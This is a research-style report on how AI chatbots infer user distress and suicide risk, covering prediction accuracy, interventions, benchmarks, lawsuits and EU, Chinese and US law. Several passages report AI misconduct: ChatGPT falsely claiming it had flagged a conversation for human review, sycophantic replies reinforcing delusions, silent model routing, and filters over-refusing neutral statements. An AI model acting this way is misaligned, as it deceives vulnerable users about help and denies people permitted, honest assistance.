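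Spittal and colleagues also calculated the precision of a hypothetical model that is ten times as likely to flag a real case as a non-case, which is slightly better than the pooled results.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
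| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets treatment, and that hospitals should instead assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues found five models that had performed well on new patients, and argue that blanket criticism of suicide prediction is "not evidence-based". When tested on new data, the typical model gave a higher risk score to a person who later harmed themselves or died than to one who did not about 81% of the time, which is comparable to models in other areas of medicine. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models this way, and every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias. Seena Fazel, one of the reviewers, also helped develop one of the five recommended models.

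Despite their different conclusions, both reviews accept that a model can rank people fairly well and still have low precision, because suicide is rare. They disagree about whether a flag that is usually wrong can be useful, which depends on the intervention. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites an economic analysis of American primary care that assumed a specificity of 95%. In that analysis, safety planning and follow-up calls were worth their cost if just 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, or 0.07% would die by it. The thresholds for cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, were 1.7% and 0.2%. Spittal and colleagues reply that with recall below 50%, most of the people who need help still won't get it. That is a strong objection to giving help only to flagged patients, but it is weaker if the flag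 is used to offer them something extra.

### Predicting a death and noticing distress

These studies tried to predict future events, mostly from health records. A chatbot classifier usually has the easier task of recognising what someone is saying now. If a user writes that they want to die, the flag is correct even if they never attempt suicide.

Detecting suicidal thoughts is a different task from predicting suicide deaths. Kitchen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 0.3% of people with suicidal thoughts in non-psychiatric samples died by suicide over roughly nine years, compared with 3.9% of those who were psychiatric patients. In the non-psychiatric samples, a perfect detector of suicidal thoughts would have a precision of 100% for the thoughts but only about 0.3% for the deaths. So the 6% that Spittal and colleagues found doesn't mean that most chatbot flags are wrong.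 A company that detects disclosures with excellent precision also hasn't shown that its alerts identify people who would otherwise die.

A user saying they want to die is enough reason to show a banner offering help, because they may want help whatever happens later. A call to police depends on a forecast of what the user will do in the next few hours. Forecasts over such short periods are especially hard because so few deaths occur in them. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested a model on American veterans who had just left hospital. The 5% with the highest scores included 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days. Precision, the share of flagged veterans who died by suicide in that period, was 1.6%. For deaths within seven days, it was 0.19%.

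Some of these limits don't depend on the quality of the model. The US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide in the next 30 days. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, that group has about 6,300 people, and about 180 of the Administration's patients die by suicide each month. Even if all 180 were in the group, precision would be under 3%. An explicit statement such as "I have the pills and I'm taking them tonight" is much stronger evidence of immediate danger than anything in a health record, but most flagged messages won't be that clear.

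Acute distress is more common than suicidal intent, which should help precision, but it's also harder to detect. Suppose 5% of users are acutely distressed and a classifier has 50% recall and 90% specificity. Per 100,000 users, it would flag 2,500 people who are distressed and 9,500 who are not, so its precision would be 21%. This calculation assumes the developer measured recall and specificity against users' own reports of how they feel, not annotators' labels.

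## What interventions do when the inference is right and when it is wrong

There is little evidence on how much an intervention helps people who are flagged correctly or harms people who are flagged by mistake. Most of it concerns the quality of chatbots' replies, and very little covers what happens to people afterwards. The table lists the usual interventions roughly in order of how much they harm someone flagged by mistake.

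| Intervention | Effect on someone flagged by mistake | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tone | A gentler reply, possibly a less accurate one | Yes |
| Helpline banner | A notice to close | Yes |
| Model switch | Replies from a model they didn't choose | Yes |
| Refusal or ended chat | No answer, or no conversation | Partly |
| Alert to a parent or contact | A reviewer reads the chat, and a relative may believe something false | No |
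| Police | Officers at the door | No |

### Better replies and warmer ones

The best evidence that interventions help is for changes to the model's reply. In October 2025, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance on AI, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. In an automated test on more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of replies, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of the guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in real traffic.

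The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Random disagreement usually makes the difference between two models look smaller, so it doesn't account for the improvement. But it means experts often disagree about how to reply to a distressed user, even when nobody disputes that the user is distressed.

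Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The figures also cover only replies, so they don't measure whether anyone felt better or sought help.

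A kinder tone can make a model less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on the result. They tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's illustration, the warm model agrees with a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat.

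Retraining in itself doesn't seem to cause the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals to 3 points higher. The models all date from 2024, and the warm versions were permanently warm, whereas a distress flag would make a model warmer for one conversation. But the researchers also found signs of the same trade-off between warmth and accuracy when they instructed models to be warmer, which is closer to what a flag might do. Someone who mentions a terrible week while asking about a drug dose could therefore get a more sympathetic answer that is more likely to be wrong, whether or not the flag was correct. A safer design would add a question or a referral to the reply without making the rest of it more agreeable.

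### Helplines

A helpline banner takes a second or two to close. It is unclear whether it helps people in danger, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published how many users contact a helpline after seeing a banner.

The number of referrals is a poor substitute for that figure. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family is suing OpenAI. OpenAI said in its defence that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The two sides disagree about what caused his death, but if OpenAI's count is right, more than 100 referrals did not prevent it. A suggestion may also become easier to ignore the more often someone has ignored it.

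### The complaints about routing

A model switch is more intrusive than a banner because the user loses a model they chose, perhaps without knowing it. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying subscribers were furious when ChatGPT began routing emotional conversations to another model in September 2025. They couldn't turn the routing off, and it was hard to tell when it happened. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater" and complained of "silent overrides".

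In a reply reproduced by Willison, Nick Turley compared the system to OpenAI's existing practice of sending difficult questions to a reasoning model. He wrote that the goal was for answers to follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users can ask ChatGPT which model is active, but this helps only those who already suspect a switch.

Some neurodivergent users and people under stress had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or manage daily challenges, according to The Decoder. They complained that it now blocked more content and reacted too cautiously to neutral statements. One accused OpenAI of "outright denying service" to mentally ill and neurodivergent customers.

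These complaints come from people who chose to speak up, so they can't show how many users were unhappy. Some were about GPT-5's colder manner in general. Many of these users wanted GPT-4o back because they found it more empathetic, yet clinicians judged the updated GPT-5 better in difficult conversations. Switching a suicidal user from GPT-4o to that model would probably have improved the reply. Someone planning a funeral was in no danger and lost the model they preferred. A trigger this broad will affect many more people like that than people in crisis.

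### Refusals and silence

Refusing to give dangerous information can prevent harm directly, and it can be justified even when the user's state is unclear. It doesn't have to end the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes safe completions, a training method that teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, sometimes by giving only a partial or high-level answer. A novelist flagged by mistake might then lose some technical detail but could continue with the scene.

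Not answering at all is a much harsher intervention, and a filter can apply it to the wrong people. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. One model, as its provider served it, returned nothing in 7.5% of the conversations, including 34.2% of those that followed a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter was evidently far more sensitive to agitation than to a stated plan, and a safeguard needs to avoid confusing emotion with danger in this way. A test that credited refusals would have counted every empty response as a success.

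### Alerts to relatives

An alert can reach someone who is able to help in person, but a company can't take it back once it is sent. OpenAI justifies Trusted Contact by citing expert guidance that social connection is among the most important protections against suicide. Arthur Evans, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association, makes a similar point in the announcement. Both support having someone to turn to, but neither shows that an automated message to that person helps. OpenAI published no results on that question when it launched the feature.

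A false alert could frighten a relative, start an argument, or lead the user never to mention dark thoughts again. Even a correct alert could do harm if, for example, an abusive parent learns from it that a teenager has been confiding in a chatbot. Adults can reduce this risk because they choose their own contact and can change or remove that person at any time. Human review reduces the number of false alerts, but it also reduces privacy because a reviewer reads the conversation even if no alert follows.

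### Police

There is no public evidence on how often chatbot companies' calls to the police prevent or cause harm. One case shows what can go wrong, although a relative made the call. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his delusions and anger, but its safety filters eventually activated and it urged him to seek help.

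That same day, after an altercation, Taylor's father called the police in the hope that they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. It was his father, not an AI system, who called the police, and he was right that his son was in crisis. The case shows that a correct judgement about danger doesn't make a police response safe, though one case can't show how often such visits end badly. Someone flagged by mistake would face some of the same risk without any benefit.

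### Recognising a crisis and still giving incomplete help

DistressBench tests what models do once a user is in trouble. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in English. Each conversation has a checklist of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. Three AI judges marked the replies by majority vote. Their verdicts agreed with those of individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between pairs of clinicians.

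The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. The next table shows results for six of the seven criterion types.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
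| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The models were good at avoiding harm and fairly good at recognising distress, but much weaker at acting on it. They met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations, counting each model's repeated runs separately. In 12,824 of those, or 35.3%, they missed at least one action that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service or suggesting a safety step. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

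Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action, which make up the 35.3%, and found that 82% still offered some route to human help in the final reply. Only 5.5% never offered one. If those 200 are typical, about 6% of conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis ended with a reply that offered no route to help, and about 2% never offered one. The common failure was incomplete or generic advice. In 21% of the multi-turn cases they examined, the model had offered a route earlier but left it out of its final reply.

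To find out why models omit things from their replies, the researchers showed 22 models pairs of replies and asked which was the better message. One was the model's own reply, which had failed a criterion, and the other met that criterion. The models didn't know which was which. In a separate condition, the researchers disclosed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the scoring weight the models had lost, they could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not chosen it as the better message. For 4.1%, they could not tell which reply met it. When the missing item was a practical resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out.

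This suggests that the models' replies often follow a different standard from the clinicians', and the clinicians' standard isn't always obviously better. Longer replies tended to score higher. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and someone in a crisis may not read a reply that long. A simple adjustment for length moved that model from first to seventh. Rein and colleagues also found only a weak link between the overall score and clinicians' general judgement of a reply. The conversations were simulated and the criteria assume American services, so the benchmark can't show how real users would respond.

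The models also didn't do noticeably better when the danger was more urgent. Their average score was 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was already doing so. A more accurate distress flag would not fix this, because the model that receives the conversation also has to respond differently.

### Flags that allegedly led to no action

In the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content between September 2024 and April 2025, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family says the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The family contrasts this with ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. No court has decided whether these allegations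 are true. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that families' lawsuits against OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court in November 2026.

If the numbers are accurate, the system had flagged many messages. A rule triggered only by individual scores above 90% would have been triggered 23 times over several months. A rule based on the number of flags over time could have been triggered by the weekly increase, even though about half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less. The family also alleges that the system missed the risk in the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scoring it 0% for self-harm. The conversations of the previous months would have provided the missing context.

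OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company says he told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. This doesn't contradict the alleged flags. A system could have flagged hundreds of messages and suggested help a hundred times without anyone at the company learning that he was in danger.

### Allan Brooks and a false promise of human review

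Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He believed this for about three weeks, and the conversation ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours. Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

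Adler ran ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. More than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism. These classifiers rate the chatbot's messages and don't infer what the user feels. They are easier to validate because a reader can check from the text whether a reply flatters someone. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". But he applied the classifiers after the event, and Futurism noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using them, so the results don't show that anyone received a warning and ignored it.

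When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it had sent "multiple critical flags" and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Such a promise is itself harmful, because someone who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described a "severe psychological impact", so the team didn't need to infer his distress. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage what it remembered about him. He tried twice more to explain the problem, without success. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its handling of distress. The improvements may well be real, but a better classifier wouldn't have made the support team address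 what Brooks had told them.

### Cheap actions and weak signals

By the earlier calculation, showing a helpline banner is worthwhile even when only 12% of flags are right. Acting on such weak signals may also reach people in danger who never say so outright.

The main objection is that false alarms may discourage people from talking. *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being prompted, that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The data are from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and nobody can verify what those users would otherwise have done. But if chatbots do help some people this way, those people lose that help when false alarms drive them away. Someone who often writes about grief, chronic pain or past trauma will also get many more false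 flags than someone who asks about spreadsheets, so the people most likely to be put off are the ones who use the chatbot to talk about their feelings.

People who know software is monitoring their emotions may hide them. In a 2023 study of emotion-reading software at work, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers and found that people may perform the emotions expected of them to keep their real ones private. The effect could be weaker in a private chat, because an employer has more power over a worker than a chatbot company has over a user. If users do hide their emotions there, the classifier's recall would gradually fall as they learned which phrases to avoid.

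A rough calculation with invented rates shows how large this effect would have to be to cancel out the banners' benefit. Suppose a company shows 1,000 banners, 120 to people at risk and 880 to others. If 5% of those at risk contact a helpline because of the banner, six people get help. Suppose also that 5% of the other 880, or 44 people, will be at risk later and would get help by telling the chatbot, unless an unnecessary banner has put them off. The banners would have to put off six of those 44 people, or about 14%, to cancel out the benefit. That seems high for one banner that a user can close, but less far-fetched for someone who gets a banner every few days.

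There is a good case for acting on weak signals when the intervention is a single banner or a gentle question. The case weakens when the intervention is repeated, or when the user can't see or refuse it. OpenAI's routing in September 2025 was temporary and in that sense reversible, but users experienced it as secret and compulsory. OpenAI could have made the same switch less objectionable by announcing it and letting users decline.

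### Outcomes nobody has published

The available studies count flags, grade replies or collect complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published what happened to the people involved, or how often users later say that a flag was right. It isn't known how many users who see a banner get help, or whether those who receive an alert visit, call or make things worse. Nobody has shown that any of these interventions reduces suicide attempts. The effect of a false flag on what people write afterwards is also unknown. Some may carry on as before, while others may become guarded or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

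Companies could study some effects of these interventions without withholding help from anyone who is clearly in danger. If a banner appears above a score of 0.70, users who score 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike, but only those who score 0.71 see it. Comparing the two groups a few weeks later would give a fair estimate of the banner's effect on people near the threshold. The company could count how many had used the helpline link and how many still wrote openly about their feelings, then ask a sample of volunteers whether they had welcomed the banner.

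## Laws that forbid, restrict or require emotion inference

Companies designed most of these interventions, but governments have begun to forbid some and require others. Few of these laws depend on how accurate the system is. The European Union bans software that infers the emotions of workers and students from their voices or faces. China requires companion apps to detect when a user is in danger and contact someone. Illinois restricts emotion detection in therapy, while California and New York require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal statements.

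### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. These are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret biometric data broadly to include faces, voices, gait, heartbeat and typing patterns. The guidelines are non-binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, points out in *Prohibited practices*, but they are the most detailed official account of how the rules should work.

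The guidelines count attitudes as emotions, so a company can't avoid the rules by saying that its software detects an angry attitude. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count, so systems that warn tired drivers fall outside the definition. Detecting an obvious expression isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Software may detect that a news presenter is smiling, for example, but it becomes emotion recognition once it infers that the presenter is happy. A voice assistant could likewise detect shouting and turn up its own volume without falling under the definition, unless it also inferred that the person was furious.

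The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does not cover systems that infer emotion from written words alone. The guidelines give the example of software that analyses the tone of an article, and more generally exclude systems that infer emotions without biometric data. If a user types "I can't do this anymore. I just want it to be over," a classifier that infers emotion from those words falls outside the definition, but one that does so by measuring how haltingly the user typed them falls within it.

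Speech is harder to classify because it contains both words and a voice. The guidelines give no example of a system that transcribes a call and analyses only the transcript. The definition, read literally, would probably exclude such a system, since words aren't biometric. But many current models process audio directly, and a developer may not be able to show whether an output came from the words or the tone.

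The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, identifies another difficulty in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition lacks that condition, and the Commission relies on the difference, but the Act's preamble says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court gave that sentence more weight than the Commission does, the rules might not apply at all to software that infers anger from a voice but can't identify the speaker.

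### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The EU's data protection authorities had wanted a general prohibition on inferring emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

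Recital 44, the part of the preamble that explains the ban, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. It says that emotional expression varies considerably across cultures, across situations and within one person, and lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three tests to facial expressions, and the guidelines cite their review in a footnote, through an article from the American Civil Liberties Union. The recital also raises the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people are poorly placed to refuse and a wrong or intrusive inference could affect their jobs or grades.

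Imbalances of power explain the scope of the ban better than doubts about scientific validity do. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(f) prohibits a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices but allows it to track anger in its customers' voices, for instance to help staff cope with difficult callers. The same model could be used on both speakers in a conversation, and there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate for the customer. A ban based mainly on doubts about validity would therefore protect both people.

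The European Commission reads "workplace" broadly, so the ban covers home offices and virtual spaces, and protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and people on probation. A supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its cashiers are happy, and an employer may not monitor the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even to prevent conflict. In education, the ban covers every level from schools to vocational training, including admissions. It applies to a language-learning app that infers emotions from a user's voice if a school requires students to use the app, but not if someone chooses to use it at home.

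Some training uses are allowed. A call centre can use emotion recognition to help an employee practise, provided that the results never reach human resources and can't affect promotion or pay. Student actors can use it in role plays if the results don't affect their marks. These exceptions make sense if the danger lies in how an institution uses the inference, though an employee may reasonably doubt that the results will stay private.

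### When safety is a good enough reason

The guidelines interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, so they don't permit every system meant to protect people in distress. The medical exception covers only therapeutic use of a device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. The use must be strictly necessary, proportionate, and limited in time and scale. The organisation must also consider whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose, and it can't reuse the data for anything else.

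General monitoring of wellbeing fails this test. Under the guidelines, a system to detect burnout or depression at work or in education would remain prohibited. An employer also may not use a digital assistant to measure workers' anxiety, unless stress or poor concentration poses a specific danger, for example when workers operate dangerous machinery. Systems that help autistic employees or students are a permitted medical use.

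Suicide risk falls between these examples. A university that wanted to scan students' voices for signs of suicidal crisis could argue that it was protecting life, but it would have to explain why it couldn't ask students how they were or offer counselling to everyone. Continuous scanning of all students would probably fail, and the weak evidence for such systems would make it harder to show that they were necessary.

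The ban in Article 5(1)(f) may not cover suicidal intent, because it mentions only emotions, whereas the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions "emotions or intentions". The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the wording unclear and gives suicidal intentions as an example of what the ban might include. Read literally, the ban would stop a university from inferring sadness from a student's voice but might let it infer suicidal intent. That would fit the distinction between an emotion and a danger, but nothing suggests that lawmakers intended it, and there is even less evidence that intent can be inferred from tone alone.

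### Other uses and the postponed rules

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, document the system, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. An accuracy figure will be hard to interpret unless the provider also states whose emotion labels it was measured against.

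These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The workplace and education ban remains in force.

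Article 50(3) separately requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. This duty is one of the Act's transparency rules, not its high-risk rules, and has applied since August 2026. It doesn't cover a router that works from typed messages, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes text. If it did, it would address one of the complaints about ChatGPT's routing, that users couldn't tell when a system had judged their conversation emotional.

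Some emotion recognition could still be illegal under other parts of the Act, such as the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which the guidelines mention. An AI companion that detected loneliness in a user's voice and used it to sell a subscription might break one of these bans if all the conditions were met, including significant harm.

### Budapest Bank

European regulators acted against emotion inference before the AI Act. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached several GDPR principles by using AI to recognise emotions in the voices of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions as part of its voice analysis, and said it needed to weigh interests separately for employees because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.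 The AI Act's ban was later based on much the same reasoning.

The decision also shows that a regulator can intervene without explicitly classifying data as biometric. The Hungarian authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and scrutinised it more closely because of the risks of the AI. A similar argument could apply to text. A company that infers sadness from someone's messages is still processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis and has to tell the user what it is doing. Output about suicidal thoughts or depression would normally count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

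The GDPR protected Budapest Bank's customers, while the AI Act's ban would protect only the staff on such calls. But the GDPR is less predictable, because a company has to weigh its interests against those of the people affected and may learn only after an investigation that it got the balance wrong.

### China's duty to intervene

China's rules address the opposite concern, that a companion app will fail to notice a user in danger. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, whether through text, images, audio or video. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction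 Services* (2026) notes that customer service, work assistants, education and similar services are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

The central provision is Article 13, which a Japanese law firm has translated in full in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). It requires providers to identify risks to users' safety promptly, while protecting their privacy, and sets out two levels of response:

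- If the provider finds that a user is showing extreme emotions, the app must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
- If the provider finds that a user has clearly shown a threat to life or health, such as suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, it must step in with assistance and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

To make the second response possible, providers must ask users for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register. Providers must also remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must display a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. Providers of apps with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must carry out a safety assessment that covers how they identify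 and respond to users in extreme situations.

Latham & Watkins put the fines at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which threatens a large provider far more than the fines do.

### What changed from the draft

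The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft would have required providers to be able to recognise a user's state and "assess users' emotions and their degree of dependency", according to an unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final text drops that general duty.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
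|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Assess them, and intervene if they are extreme | Respond when the provider finds extreme emotions |
| Dependence | Assess its degree, and intervene in cases of addiction | Display a notice when the provider finds signs of it |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers assistance and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
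| Contact details at registration | Required for minors and elderly users | Required from users generally |

The final measures require providers to identify safety risks, and mention extreme emotions only as something a provider may find. News coverage often misses this change from the draft. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, and Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* lists mandatory distress detection among the main requirements. Both fairly summarize what companies will have to do in practice, because an app can't respond to extreme emotions that it never looks for. But a provider that looked mainly for explicit statements of danger would have a better argument that it complied under the final measures than under the draft.

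This improves validity, because assessing every user's emotions would have required a system to judge people who had disclosed nothing, about whom models have the least evidence. Dependence is also hard to infer. Someone who talks to an app for four hours a day may be dependent on it, or may be ill in bed for a week. The two-hour reminder doesn't require inferring dependence, because a timer can trigger it.

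The loss of the human operator is more worrying. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) calls the requirement for an operator "striking and logistically complicated". It also cites the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final measures dropped the operator but kept the call to a relative. Article 13 doesn't require anyone to check the flag before that call, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read a conversation before a trusted contact hears about it.

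Suppose an app with 100,000 users relies on a classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity, and contacts a relative after every flag. If 1% of its users are in danger, it will contact 900 families correctly and 990 by mistake. At the 0.15% that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, it will contact 135 correctly and 999 by mistake. The real number of mistakes should be lower, because the word "clearly" in Article 13 limits alerts to users who have made the danger plain, and a company may add its own reviewers. However, Article 13 also says "promptly", which gives a company that fears punishment for a late alert a reason to skip the review.

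Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University told Xinhua that AI systems could offer supportive replies for general risks and alert users' contacts in more serious cases. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 和 汪, 2026) argues that China's final measures use too narrow a standard of vulnerability, and that regulators should also consider users' mental condition. This would direct protection to people who may need it more than the average teenager or pensioner. But unless users reported their condition, the app would have to infer it, so the law would again depend on the least reliable kind of judgement.

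### A test that could discourage detection

The scope of China's rules may depend on emotion recognition. While the draft was open for comment, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write Chinese technical standards, proposed a test for when an AI system engages in "emotional interaction". As Singer and Sheehan describe it, the system would have to meet two of three criteria: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style".

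This test has the advantage of regulating what a system does instead of what its maker calls it. But an ordinary chatbot that scans messages for distress and answers more carefully when it finds some meets the first two criteria because of that safeguard. A rival that ignores users' emotions and answers everyone in the same breezy tone might meet none. If a standard adopted this test without exempting safety features, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could most easily avoid the rules by removing its distress detection.

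Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were removing user-created agents before the rules took effect, so users lost characters they had confided in. The distress provisions are only one possible reason for the removals. The rules also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and restrict training on sensitive chat data, and a platform with a huge number of user-made characters would struggle to check them all.

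### Illinois, California and New York

The United States has no national law on emotion inference, so the rules come from the states. Illinois has the most direct restriction. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions, or communicate with clients as a therapist would. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

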